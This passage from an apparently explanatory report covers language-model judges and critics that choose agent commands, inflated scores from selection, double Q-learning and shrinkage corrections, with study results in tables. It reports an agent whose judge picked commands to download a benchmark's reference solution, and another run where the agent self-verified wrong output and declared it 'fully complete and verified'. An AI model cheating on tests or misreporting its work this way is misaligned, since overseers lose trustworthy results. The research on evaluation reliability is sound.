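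Training reduced the leniency. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on about 97,000 judgements that several strong judges had agreed on, then trained it further on failures that looked like successes. The share of failed attempts it caught rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, while the share of successful ones it accepted fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. On the hard cases, the share of failures it caught rose from 14.1% to 57.6%.

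### More candidates for the same judge

A larger pool of candidates may not help if the judge is weak. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan analysed a simplified mathematical model in which a judge helps select among $k$ sampled predictions. If the judge's standard is close to the true one, the error keeps falling as $k$ grows. If it is far off, more samples can increase the error once $k$ passes an optimal value. They report the same pattern in an experiment with a language model as the judge.

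*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on a fixed pool of 128 solutions to each mathematics problem, all written by Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems on which each judge's top-scoring solution was right. The first five judges were only prompted, while the last was specially trained and could run Python code to check calculations.

| Judge | Best of 32 | Best of 64 | Best of 128 |
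|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.0 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 52.2 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 66.2 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.0 | 72.6 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained, with Python | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 |

A single solution was right about 47% of the time, according to figures from a related test. Llama 3.1 8B was therefore no better than a random choice, while the prompted Qwen3 4B added about 25 points. Going from 64 to 128 candidates gave none of the prompted judges a gain larger than chance could explain. The trained judge kept improving on this test, but on the easier GSM8K it stayed at about 93% for every pool size.

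Running code accounted for only a small part of the trained judge's advantage. Without Python, the judge still reached 77.4% with 128 candidates. It also checked each solution in several stages, once forwards from the problem and once backwards from the answer. This took more than three times as many tokens as a single reading.

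## Choosing an agent's next step with a judge or critic

In most of the experiments so far, a bad choice affected only one answer. When an agent selects each command, its choice determines the state in which it makes the next one. A good command can make every later step easier, while one that deletes the only copy of an input file can make the task impossible, however well the judge chooses afterwards.

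### How single choices add up over a run

Bhandari and colleagues give a condition under which selection at every step improves the whole run. It is easiest to see when the only reward is 1 for success at the end and there is no discounting. $V(s)$ is then the chance that the generator would succeed from state $s$ without any selection. Running action $a$ changes this chance by $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ on average, a quantity called the *advantage* of the action. When the run ends, $V$ is either 1 or 0. Adding up the changes from the first state to the last gives

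$$P(\text{success with selection}) - P(\text{success without}) = E\Big[\sum_t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the states and actions of the agent that uses selection. On average, each term is the selection gain at one step. Selection therefore helps if the gains add up to more than zero, even if some of the choices are worse than random.

Bhandari and colleagues prove a version with a discount factor below 1, which gives later gains less weight. They also write the average gain in a state as the gain from a perfect judge minus the loss from the actual judge missing the best candidate. The average gain stays positive even if the judge often misses the best candidate, as long as the loss is smaller than the gain from a perfect judge. The judge doesn't have to produce scores.

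The result averages over the states that the selecting agent reaches, which may differ from the states used to test the judge. It also assumes that choosing doesn't affect the task itself, which isn't quite true in practice. Bhandari and colleagues gave every run the same eight-hour limit, and with eight candidates per step, the share of one generator's attempts that ran out of time rose from 2.0% to 4.4%.

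Nobody knows the advantages of individual commands, but the equation gives their average from the success rates. In the largest improvement Bhandari and colleagues found, the success rate rose by 10.7 percentage points in runs that averaged 34 steps, or about 0.3 points per step. If an agent with a 60% chance of success deletes a file that it needs and can't recover, its chance falls to zero, which cancels the gain from about 200 average choices.

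### One small generator with weak and strong judges

Kang and colleagues tested different judges with the same generator, TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work. The generator attempted 98 tasks from the TerminalBench-Lite benchmark three times each. They gave each judge the task, the earlier commands with their output, and the candidate commands, but not the generator's reasoning. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. With a single command per step and no judge, 50.0% succeeded.

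| Judge | Format | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first valid command | – | – | 49.7 |
| TMAX-9B | Listwise | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| TMAX-9B | Pointwise | 52.7 | 52.4 |
| TMAX-9B | Pairwise | 54.4 | 54.8 |
| TMAX-9B, trained as a judge | Pairwise | 55.4 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Listwise | 64.6 | 68.0 |

Generating eight commands and running the first valid one had no effect, so the gains in the other rows come from judging. The gap between 51.0% and 68.0% is the clearest result, because both judges used the same format and chose among eight commands from the same generator. TMAX-9B often wrote commands that would have led to success, but it didn't choose them when it was the judge.

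The smaller differences are less certain. The 95% interval for the gain is −0.7 to 10.2 points when TMAX-9B judges pairs of its own commands, and 1.4 to 12.9 points for the trained judge. Pairwise judging produced about 126,000 tokens of judgments per run, compared with 600 for listwise judging.

Kang and colleagues trained the better TMAX-9B judge on about 117,000 pairwise judgments by GPT-5.6 Sol. In 1,355 saved states from other tasks, the judge and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the same command first 38.5% of the time before training and 57.8% after. Agreement was 68.1% in the first four steps of a run and 54.1% in steps 17 to 32. The trained judge may therefore be weaker late in a run, when the history is longer, although disagreeing with GPT-5.6 Sol isn't always a mistake.

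The gains varied on other benchmarks. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, TMAX-9B succeeded in 21.7% of attempts alone, 27.3% when it judged its own commands and 26.6% with the trained judge. On FeatureBench-Mini, its success rate rose from 1.4% alone to 5.8% when it judged its own commands and 7.2% with the trained judge, but these were only one, four and five successes in 69 attempts. In seven combinations of benchmark, generator and agent software, having an untrained model judge its own commands never lowered the average success rate. However, results on some types of task can worsen even when the average improves. With a 27-billion-parameter version of TMAX and a trained judge, success on scientific computing tasks fell by 10 points while the overall rate rose by 5.

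### Judges that are stronger than the generator

Bhandari and colleagues tested larger generators on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four attempts at each. Their judges, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, chose listwise. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Generator | Judge | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | Kimi-K3 | 47.5 | 53.1 | 58.1 |
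| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 47.5 | 52.5 | 52.2 |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | Kimi-K3 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 77.2 |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 |

Averaged over the two judges, Qwen3.6 reached 52.8% with four candidates and 55.2% with eight, while K2-Horizon reached 77.9% and 76.7%. Qwen3.6 improved from four to eight candidates only when Kimi-K3 was the judge. With two candidates, the results were close to those with one. Bhandari and colleagues give no intervals for these rates. Kang and colleagues calculated intervals of about five points or more either way for a similar number of tasks, so the fall for K2-Horizon could easily be due to chance.

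Both studies used at most eight candidates. That is too few to tell whether success would eventually fall with more candidates, as it did when some reward models chose among hundreds of answers.

The judges were much better at these tasks than the generators. Bhandari and colleagues cite success rates of about 88% for Kimi-K3 working alone, and give both 82% and 90% for DeepSeek. Letting Kimi-K3 carry out the whole task would therefore work far better than having it pick commands for Qwen3.6. Selection also multiplied the number of tokens the models wrote by between 3.6 and 8.7. The experiment shows that a strong judge can recognise better commands before anyone runs them, but it gives little evidence of how well a model can judge the commands of a generator as strong as itself.

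Selection also changed how the agents worked. The average run fell from 65–70 steps to about 41 with four candidates and 35 with eight. The judges preferred commands that edited files or ran tests over commands that only read something. For K2-Horizon, the share of attempts that ran out of context (the amount of text the model can take in) fell from 4.2% to 0.1% with eight candidates. Wrong submissions stayed at about 20%, so its gain came mostly from finishing more tasks. For Qwen3.6, wrong submissions fell from 44.9% to 34.6%.

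A judge that rewards apparent progress might also favour cheating, which would raise the success rate without any real improvement. Bhandari and colleagues had an AI agent inspect all 2,300 successful attempts for cheating, and it flagged 17, at about the same rate with and without selection. In one of them, the judge picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code, then kept picking commands that downloaded it and read the reference solution.

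### Following a good and a bad choice

In one run by Kang and colleagues, the judge succeeded by picking the only one of eight candidates that contained a good command. A web application had to pass its tests, but a test file that the agent wasn't allowed to change caused an error. One candidate told the test program to ignore that error's code. Another tried to do so with the wrong setting, and a third created a configuration file that nothing would read. The judge picked the first, and all the tests passed. The generator had failed all three attempts at this task on its own, but it succeeded in all three with selection. Part of the judge's explanation was wrong, because it called the second candidate's setting invalid when it was a real setting with a different purpose.

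In another case, selection caused the failure. Bhandari and colleagues describe a task in which Qwen3.6 had to merge user data from three files and write a report of any conflicts. The report had to label the values `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`. Without selection, Qwen3.6 passed in all four attempts. With Kimi-K3 as judge and eight candidates, the run went wrong at the fourth step:

1. Six of the eight candidates used the right labels. One used `a`, `b` and `c`, and one was broken.
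2. Only two candidates both wrote a program and ran it, which Kimi-K3 preferred. It rejected one of these, which had the right labels, because it expected a crash. It picked the other, which had the wrong labels.
3. The chosen program crashed too. The agent fixed the crash and then checked the report against its own wrong labels, so the check passed.
4. Kimi-K3 picked the one candidate that submitted the work, calling the task "fully complete and verified".

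A random pick at the fourth step would have used the right labels three times out of four. The mistake was easy to undo, but the agent's own check then hid it. Later candidates and judgments all relied on a history in which the work appeared correct.

Other commands do damage as soon as they run. In a saved state from Kang and colleagues, the agent had to leave a server running on port 9090. One candidate command was meant to kill every process whose command line contained `9090` or `main.go`, and then start the server. Its own command line contained both, so it could kill itself before starting the server. The trained judge gave this command 7 out of 10 and the alternative 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave them 2 and 9. The trained judge's output mentioned that the pattern was broad, but its score rewarded what the command was meant to do.

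### A critic that orders 57% of pairs correctly

A critic can improve an agent's choices a lot even if it seems barely better than a coin flip at comparing actions. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The generator and the critic were both built on a 4-billion-parameter model. The critic estimated the chance of success from a state, so the researchers scored each action by the state it led to.

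At every step, the generator proposed four actions. The researchers ran each distinct action for one step in a copy of the game, had the critic value the resulting states, and then took the highest-valued action in the real game. They also tried having the critic value states predicted by a world model, here a language model that writes what the game would print next. The table gives the success rate over 274 games.

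| How the agent chose | Success |
|---|---|
| A single proposed action | 54.4% |
| The most frequent of four proposals | 56.9% |
| Critic, actual next state | 70.4% |
| Critic, actual next state without newly revealed objects | 59.1% |
| Critic, next state predicted by a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, next state predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7% |

The critic's choice beat the most frequent proposal by 13.5 points (standard error 2.8). Yet in a separate test, the critic correctly ordered only 57% of 195 pairs of actions from the same state. Gao and colleagues determined the correct order by letting the generator continue three times after each action and keeping the pairs in which one action led to more successes.

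The two results are compatible because most choices hardly matter. The critic's values for the two actions in a pair typically differed by only 0.008. It was right 53% of the time in the half of the pairs with the smallest differences, and 71% of the time in the quarter with the largest. In 12 pairs, one action had succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of these pairs correctly.

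An example with invented figures shows how this adds up. Suppose the two actions barely differ in 80% of choices, and the critic picks the better one half the time. In the other 20%, the better action raises the chance of success by 10 points, and the critic picks it 85% of the time. The critic is right in 57% of all choices. Compared with a random pick, it raises the chance of success by 3.5 points in each choice that matters, or 0.7 points per choice on average. Over 20 steps that comes to 14 points, about as much as in the experiment.

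The 57% also understates how good the critic is, because three continuations per action are a noisy test. If one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%, the better action comes out ahead in only 63% of the tests that show a difference, so even a perfect critic would appear wrong in more than a third of them. With 195 pairs, the 57% also has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

An agent on a real computer couldn't expect to reach 70.4%, because that result depends on running each action in a copy of the game. Doing so reveals, for example, what is inside a cabinet before the agent decides to open it. When the researchers deleted the newly revealed objects from the text, success fell to 59.1%. The 66.4% with predicted states is a fairer figure, since the agent ran only the action it had chosen. The world model predicted new objects exactly only 26% of the time, but plausible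 guesses about a cabinet's contents apparently still helped the critic. Predicting what a shell command will do is probably harder than predicting the next line of a text game.

The link between score differences and accuracy also held in ScienceWorld, a harder game about school science experiments. Late in training, when two actions led to different results, the critic preferred the better one 84% of the time if its values for them were far apart, but was near chance if they were closer. Gao and colleagues used such results to decide how much weight to give each comparison in training.

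### Choosing among finished attempts

In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) compared three evaluators that chose among an agent's finished attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. Their 32-billion-parameter coding agent solved 55.0% of the problems in a single attempt. For the comparison, they generated eight attempts per problem.

Their own evaluator generated a predicted test report for each attempt, then predicted whether all the tests would pass. It did this three times per attempt and selected the attempt with the most predicted passes. Success rose steadily with more attempts, reaching 68.2% with eight. Two older evaluators, which judged the record of the attempt directly, reached 59.4% and 59.6%. One stopped improving at about five attempts, and the other fluctuated after three.

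Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated test report. But their evaluator also received the unit tests and a correct solution to the problem, while the older ones had only the agent's record. A developer who had a correct solution would not need the agent, so 68.2% isn't a realistic estimate for new problems. The result shows that an evaluator with better information can make use of more candidates. But the evaluator's reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that, even with the correct solution, it accepted about 27% of the attempts that failed the real tests.

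Kang and colleagues also tested selection among finished attempts without such help. When TMAX-9B chose among three of its own attempts, success rose from 50.0% to 55.1%. At least one of the three attempts succeeded on 69.4% of the tasks, so the judge achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. When the trained judge had also selected the commands within each attempt, the final choice succeeded 66.3% of the time. Choosing among seven ordinary attempts succeeded 59.2% of the time and had a higher estimated cost.

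Success fell from 38.8% to 34.7% when a weaker judge, the 4-billion-parameter version of TMAX, chose among three of its own attempts. That is a difference of four tasks out of 98 and could be due to chance. When a trained judge selected the commands, letting the same model choose among attempts raised success from 43.9% to 46.9%.

### Scores and results for the chosen actions

None of these four studies measured inflation. Bhandari and colleagues' judges gave no scores, and Kang and colleagues' judges gave pairwise scores, which aren't probabilities of success. Gao and colleagues' critic estimated the chance of success, but they tested whether it ranked actions correctly, not whether it overestimated the chosen actions. Sun and colleagues compared predictions with real test results for attempts in general, not for the attempts that won.

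Success rates can't show how much a judge overestimates the commands it chooses. Suppose two judges always choose the same commands, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time. If one judge gives the chosen commands an average score of 0.6 and the other gives them 0.9, the inflation is zero for the first and 30 percentage points for the second. A rise in the success rate shows only that the selection gain was positive.

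Gao and colleagues report both the critics' values and the actual results for one state in ScienceWorld. The agent had to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. Focusing on the air, one of the available actions, made the task impossible because air can't be moved into a box. Critics from three training runs valued that action at between 0.03 and 0.34, and none of 24 continuations succeeded. The critics valued going to the hallway at between 0.54 and 0.80, and 19 of 24 continuations (79%) succeeded. They overrated the worse action here but still ranked it below the better one. The researchers picked this state as an illustration, so it can't show how the critics perform on average.

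Researchers could measure overestimation properly in such games because they can return to any state by replaying the earlier actions. They could record the critic's value for each chosen action, let the generator continue from there many times, and compare the average value with the success rate.

The studies also don't separate familiar actions from novel ones. The closest evidence is an experiment in ScienceWorld, where Gao and colleagues stopped updating the world model while the generator and critic kept learning. As the generator changed, it reached new states and proposed new actions, and the frozen model's predictions became less accurate. Late in training, the comparisons with the largest differences in value favoured the better action only 53% to 64% of the time, compared with 88% to 93% in a matching run with an updated world model. This is consistent with evaluators being less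 reliable on novel actions, but it was a single run, and the two generators had learned to behave differently by then. It does suggest that a large difference in scores is a reliable sign of the better action only while the evaluator is updated along with the generator.

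## Scoring the chosen action again with independent evidence

The simplest way to correct an inflated score is to choose the action with one score, then estimate its value with a second score whose errors are independent of the first's.

Let $\hat{Q}'_i$ be an unbiased second score for action $i$. The choice $c$ depends only on the first scores, so

$$E[\hat{Q}'_c] = \sum_i P(c=i)\,E[\hat{Q}'_i] = \sum_i P(c=i)\,Q_i = E[Q_c] \;\le\; \max_i Q_i.$$

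The first equality requires independence. A favourable error in the first score makes an action more likely to be chosen, but the error in the second score doesn't affect the choice, so that error still averages zero.

Scoring the chosen action again with independent evidence corrects the estimate of its value but doesn't change the choice. In the normal model with eight candidates and $t = s = 1$, the chosen action's first score averages 2.01 and its second averages 1.01, which is its average true value. The agent could instead score every candidate twice and choose the one with the highest average score. The chosen action's true value would then average 1.16, but its score would average 1.74, with no unused score left to correct the overestimate. This would also take sixteen scorings instead of nine.

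The second score becomes biased if the agent uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes performance worse by $e$, measured with a normal error of standard deviation $e$. If a developer accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, then on average the error in accepted cases is $1.53e$ and the harmful change looks like a gain of $0.53e$. An agent that runs a command only if the command's second score is high enough would need a third score for an unbiased estimate.

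### Double Q-learning

In Q-learning, the inflated maximum enters the training target and spreads to earlier actions. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) prevents this by keeping two tables of scores, A and B. After each action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one table at random to update, say A.
2. It finds the action that A scores highest in the next state.
3. It looks up B's score for that action.
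4. It moves A's score for the action just taken towards the reward plus $\gamma$ times B's score.

When the algorithm updates B, the tables swap roles. Each experience updates only one table, which keeps their errors separate. The agent can still choose its actions using the average of both tables.

Van Hasselt tested Double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 ways to bet a dollar and the option of walking away for a payoff of $0. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22, so an agent that followed these values would never have stopped playing. With a learning rate that fell more slowly, the values were still about $9.60. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

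The double estimate tends to be lower than the value of the best action. Suppose one action in the next state is worth 1, seven are worth 0, and all the errors are normal with standard deviation 1. The highest score in table A averages 1.67. The good action has the highest score in table A only 39% of the time, so table B's score for the chosen action averages 0.39. That is the correct average value of the chosen action, but it is well below the best action's value of 1. Training then passes the underestimate back to earlier actions. Both the overestimate from using table A alone and the underestimate from using both tables shrink as the tables improve, and van Hasselt proved that double Q-learning eventually reaches the correct values if every action gets enough updates.

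In the deep version that van Hasselt and colleagues tested on Atari games, the current network and its older copy replace the two tables. The two networks are identical right after each copy, so the method is briefly ordinary Q-learning again. Even so, when games began from positions that a human player had reached, the median score rose from 47.5% of the human level to 88.4%. It reached 116.7% after the researchers copied the network a third as often and changed some other settings.

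Nagarajan and colleagues later measured the remaining overestimation and found that the deep version still overestimated in all 57 games except *Montezuma's Revenge*. Training two critics with shared layers reduced the overestimate in 42 games, while two entirely separate networks often gave estimates that were too low. Scores did not improve in step with the estimates. The average score was 31% above the older method's with shared layers and 23% above it with separate networks. Giving the separate networks separate data as well reduced overestimation further but made the agents play much worse, because each critic had less data to learn from.

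### Measuring inflation in a working agent

A developer can measure overestimation by comparing the scores of the chosen actions with their real outcomes. Outcomes are the best second score because they do not share the evaluator's errors. When outcomes are unavailable, the developer can instead use a trusted evaluation that played no part in the choice.

For a coding agent whose critic estimates the chance of success, the developer could pick one step at random in each run and record the chosen command, its score and the number of candidates. The generator should then finish the run without selection, because the critic's score estimates the chance of success under that condition. If selection continued, later good choices would raise the success rate and hide part of the overestimation. In a second set of runs, the agent should execute a random candidate at the chosen step, to measure how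 much the critic overestimates success without selection. To use a judge's ratings out of ten, the developer must first convert them into success rates.

The following results are invented. The gap is the average score minus the success rate, in percentage points.

| Command executed | Runs | Average score | Success rate | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 400 | 55% | 52% | 3 | 2.5 |
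| Winner of eight | 400 | 72% | 61% | 11 | 2.5 |
| – familiar winners | 320 | 71% | 65% | 6 | 2.7 |
| – novel winners | 80 | 76% | 45% | 31 | 5.6 |

The standard error is calculated from each run's score minus its outcome (0 or 1). If these differences have a standard deviation of 49 points, the standard error for 400 runs is $49/\sqrt{400} \approx 2.5$ points. The inflation is 11 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 16. The critic overrates even random candidates by about 3 points, so selection accounts for the other 8. This 8-point estimate is less certain, with a standard error of $\sqrt{2.5^2+2.5^2} \approx 3.5$ points. The selection gain in the same runs is $61 - 52 = 9$ points.

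Among the winners, the gap is 25 points larger for novel commands than for familiar ones, a difference of about four standard errors. The developer should decide what counts as novel before looking at the results, because trying many definitions and reporting the most striking result would be another case of selection.

Repeating the test with different pool sizes helps separate selection from leniency. If the normal model holds, the part due to selection grows in proportion to $m_n$, so the total gap should be about 6 points with two candidates and 13 with sixteen. A gap that stays the same at every $n$ points to general leniency. Measuring small gaps takes many runs, about 2,400 for a standard error of one point.

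Researchers who can repeat an action from the same state can also estimate how much a perfect evaluator would gain, but this estimate too needs a second, independent score for the chosen action. Suppose eight actions each succeed half the time, and researchers try each one three times. The action with the most successes will have succeeded in 88% of its trials on average, though its true success rate is 50%. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) avoids this error by using two trials of each action to pick the best one and the third to measure its success.

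### Second judges that share the first one's errors

If a second judge tends to overrate the same commands as the first, its score for the winner will also be too high. Suppose both judges' errors are normal with the same standard deviation, and their errors on the same command have correlation $\rho$. The second judge's error on the winner then averages $\rho$ times the first judge's, so at $\rho = 0.5$, scoring again removes only half of the inflation due to selection.

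Correlations of this size are common. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of models and prompts for checking product labels. It found that judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. A second judge from another family is therefore a better check than the same model with a new prompt, but it may still leave a third of the inflation. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from right and wrong verdicts across many items, while the inflation depends on numerical errors among candidates for one decision.

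The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with two products built specifically for judging. The language models repeated nearly all of one product's confident errors, and the other product showed a similar pattern.

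Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a score is right. In Kohli's test, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have been right almost every time. Differences in item difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's overall shortfall in accuracy.

Comparing judges with each other cannot reveal the errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs of models on true claims and their false counterparts. If a model accepts both versions of a claim, anyone can see the contradiction without knowing which version is true. But if both models accept the false version and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and they agree with each other, so only checking the facts reveals the error.

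### Fresh data with the same wrong model

Statisticians often obtain a second score by splitting their data, fitting one model to each half, and using one to choose and the other to evaluate. This removes errors that come from the particular sample, but Bastani and colleagues show that the whole overestimate can remain when the error comes from the model itself.

In their treatment example, described earlier, the analyst fits a line through the origin, $\hat{\beta}t$, to doses $t$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, although the benefit drops to 0 at the maximum dose. If the benefit $f(t)$ peaks at 1 when the dose is $t_0$, the slope is

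$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{E[t f(t)]}{E[t^2]} = \frac{(1+t_0)/6}{1/3} = \frac{1+t_0}{2},$$

or 0.995 for $t_0 = 0.99$. With unlimited data, each half gives exactly this slope, so the second line repeats the first one's prediction of 0.995 at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is 0. Moving the peak closer to the maximum dose makes the line more accurate on average and the overestimate larger.

A model flexible enough to represent the truth can fail in the same way. In the refugee example, so few people in the records went to location A that the regression's penalty on large coefficients mostly determines the predictions for A. The penalty has the same effect in every large sample, so a second regression on new data repeats the error. More data would eventually solve the problem if the share of people sent to A stayed fixed, but in the proof that share shrinks as the dataset grows.

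Bastani and colleagues also looked at 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used a model to optimise decisions and reported the benefit. In 53 of them, the reported benefit was a model's prediction. Thirty-five used the same model to choose decisions and evaluate them, and only four fitted an evaluation model on separate data.

Real outcomes avoid the shared error. If past assignments were random with known probabilities, an analyst can use only the people whose actual location matches the one the new policy would choose, and weight each outcome by one over the probability of that assignment. This estimate is unbiased even if the model that made the choices is badly wrong, but it was very noisy in the simulation with 43 locations because few people matched. The developer of a coding agent can run the chosen command and see whether the task succeeds, whereas an analyst can't test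 the chosen location for a refugee who has already settled elsewhere.

### Reporting the score of a tuned prompt

The same problem arises when developers try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), the best of 100 prompts on 100 test items scored up to 8.8 percentage points above its true accuracy. Subtracting a correction that assumed the prompts were independent was worse than making no correction, because their results were strongly correlated, so the correction was far too large.

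The usual remedy is to test the chosen version on held-out tasks. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the program around a language-model agent, then tested the best-scoring versions on new tasks. Success was lower on the new tasks for both methods on all five benchmarks. Inflated tuning scores probably explain part of the drop, but on two benchmarks the new tasks may also have been harder, because the researchers had removed tasks with unstable results from the tuning set. On two other benchmarks, they tested three versions on the held-out tasks and reported the best, which reintroduces a little inflation.

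Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more careful procedure called *SIREN*. It starts when tuning has ended:

1. Freeze a shortlist of prompts or programs, and take a pool of test items that the tuning never used.
2. Split the pool at random. Score the shortlist on one half and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for better candidates.
3. Calculate the weighted average score on the other half.
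4. Repeat with new splits, ten in their experiments, and average the results.
5. Calculate a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the test items. This accounts for each item's effect on the weights as well as on the final score.

The tests covered mathematics and law questions, with eleven models, four tuning budgets and two tuning methods (random search and DSPy). The table gives the average difference from a reference value, in percentage points.

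| Reported score | Mathematics, random search | Mathematics, DSPy | Law, random search | Law, DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, scored on all items | 3.06 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 1.01 |
| Best candidate on one half, scored on the other, repeated | 2.25 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.08 |
| SIREN | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.20 |

In 42 of 44 cases on mathematics with random search, SIREN also agreed with the reference about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, while the best candidate's score agreed in only 21.

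These comparisons favour SIREN by design. The reference is SIREN's own weighted average, calculated from 100,000 splits of the same results, so ten splits were bound to come close. The weights are also nearly equal (two prompts with accuracies of 40% and 30% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%), so the reference is close to the average of the whole shortlist. A developer who deploys only the best prompt should expect to beat that average, so part of the 3.06 points is a real advantage.

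Comparing the first two rows of the table gives a better estimate of inflation, since both methods pick a single best candidate and only the first reuses the same items to score it. The rows differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four columns. This difference still slightly overstates the inflation, because choosing with all the items finds somewhat better candidates than choosing with half.

SIREN uses gradual weights because, when two candidates are nearly tied, a few items can switch the winner, which makes the uncertainty hard to calculate. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the confidence intervals contained the correct value at least 93.7% of the time with gradual weights, but as little as 89.8% of the time when the procedure picked a single winner. The intervals assume a fixed shortlist, so they don't reflect how much the result would change if the developer ran the tuning again.

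Splitting the items works here because the questions have known answers. If a judge that favors long answers scored both halves instead, a prompt that produces long answers would score too high on each.

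## Shrinking scores towards a prior expectation

Scoring the chosen action again requires independent evidence, which an agent often lacks before it must act. Its developer can still correct the first score using what is known about how good candidate actions usually are and how large the evaluator's errors are. *Shrinkage* moves each score towards a prior expectation, moving less reliable scores further.

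### The posterior mean

In the normal model, the developer's prior for an action's true value $Q$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $t$, and the score $\hat{Q}$ adds an independent error with standard deviation $s$. By Bayes' rule, the density of $Q$ given the score is proportional to the product of the two normal densities:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(Q-\mu)^2}{2t^2} - \frac{(\hat{Q}-Q)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

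The exponent is quadratic in $Q$, so the result is another normal distribution, centred where the exponent is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\mu - Q}{t^2} + \frac{\hat{Q}-Q}{s^2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E[\,Q \mid \hat{Q}\,] = \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,\hat{Q} + \frac{s^2}{t^2+s^2}\,\mu.$$

This is the *posterior mean*, a weighted average in which the score's weight is its reliability $\lambda$ and the prior mean's weight is $1 - \lambda$. If commands succeed 50% of the time on average, and both $t$ and $s$ are ten percentage points, a command that scores 70% has a posterior mean of 60%.

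The formula doesn't contain the number of candidates. The best of a thousand commands scores 96% on average instead of 70%, and the same weight of one half lowers that score to 73%, which is the command's average true value. A larger pool gets a larger correction because its top score is further from the prior mean.

### Why the disappointment disappears

Smith and Winkler proposed choosing the action with the highest posterior mean and reporting that mean as its expected value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof that this removes the average overestimate. Let $q_i$ be the posterior mean of action $i$ given all the scores, and let $c$ be the action with the highest $q_i$. The scores determine both $c$ and $q_c$, so

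$$E[\,Q_c - q_c \mid \text{scores}\,] = E[\,Q_c \mid \text{scores}\,] - q_c = 0.$$

The same reasoning shows that the choice is the best one available from those scores. If another rule picks action $j$, then

$$E[Q_c] - E[Q_j] = E[\,q_c - q_j\,] \ge 0.$$

Neither step requires normal distributions, but both require the right prior and the right model of the errors.

Picking the action with the highest adjusted value doesn't inflate the estimate again, because a posterior mean already allows for the errors that could have produced the score. A reader of Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* had objected that it should, since the adjusted values are themselves estimates. But across all actions with a given score, the posterior mean is correct on average, whatever the agent then does with them. Shrinking does make the estimate biased for a particular action. With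 $\mu = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, an excellent action with a true value of 2 has a posterior mean of only 1 on average.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

If every candidate has the same prior and the same error size, the posterior mean is the same increasing function of the score for all of them. Shrinking then changes the estimated values but not their ranking, so the agent runs the same command. The change still matters if the agent asks a person for help whenever the estimated chance of success is below 65%. It would go ahead on a raw score of 70% but ask for help after shrinking that score to 60%.

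The ranking can change when the candidates differ in reliability. In the earlier example, the familiar action scored 1.0 with an error of 0.5, and the novel action scored 2.0 with an error of 2. Both true values came from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weights are therefore

$$\lambda_{\text{familiar}} = \frac{1}{1+0.25} = 0.8, \qquad \lambda_{\text{novel}} = \frac{1}{1+4} = 0.2.$$

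Shrinkage lowers the familiar action's score from 1.0 to 0.8 and the novel action's from 2.0 to 0.4, so the agent switches to the familiar action. The novel action would need a score above 4.0 before shrinkage to be chosen.

The next table applies this to the three pools from the earlier example.

| Pool | Novel action wins, by score | Novel action wins, by posterior mean | True value of choice, by score | True value of choice, by posterior mean |
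|---|---|---|---|---|
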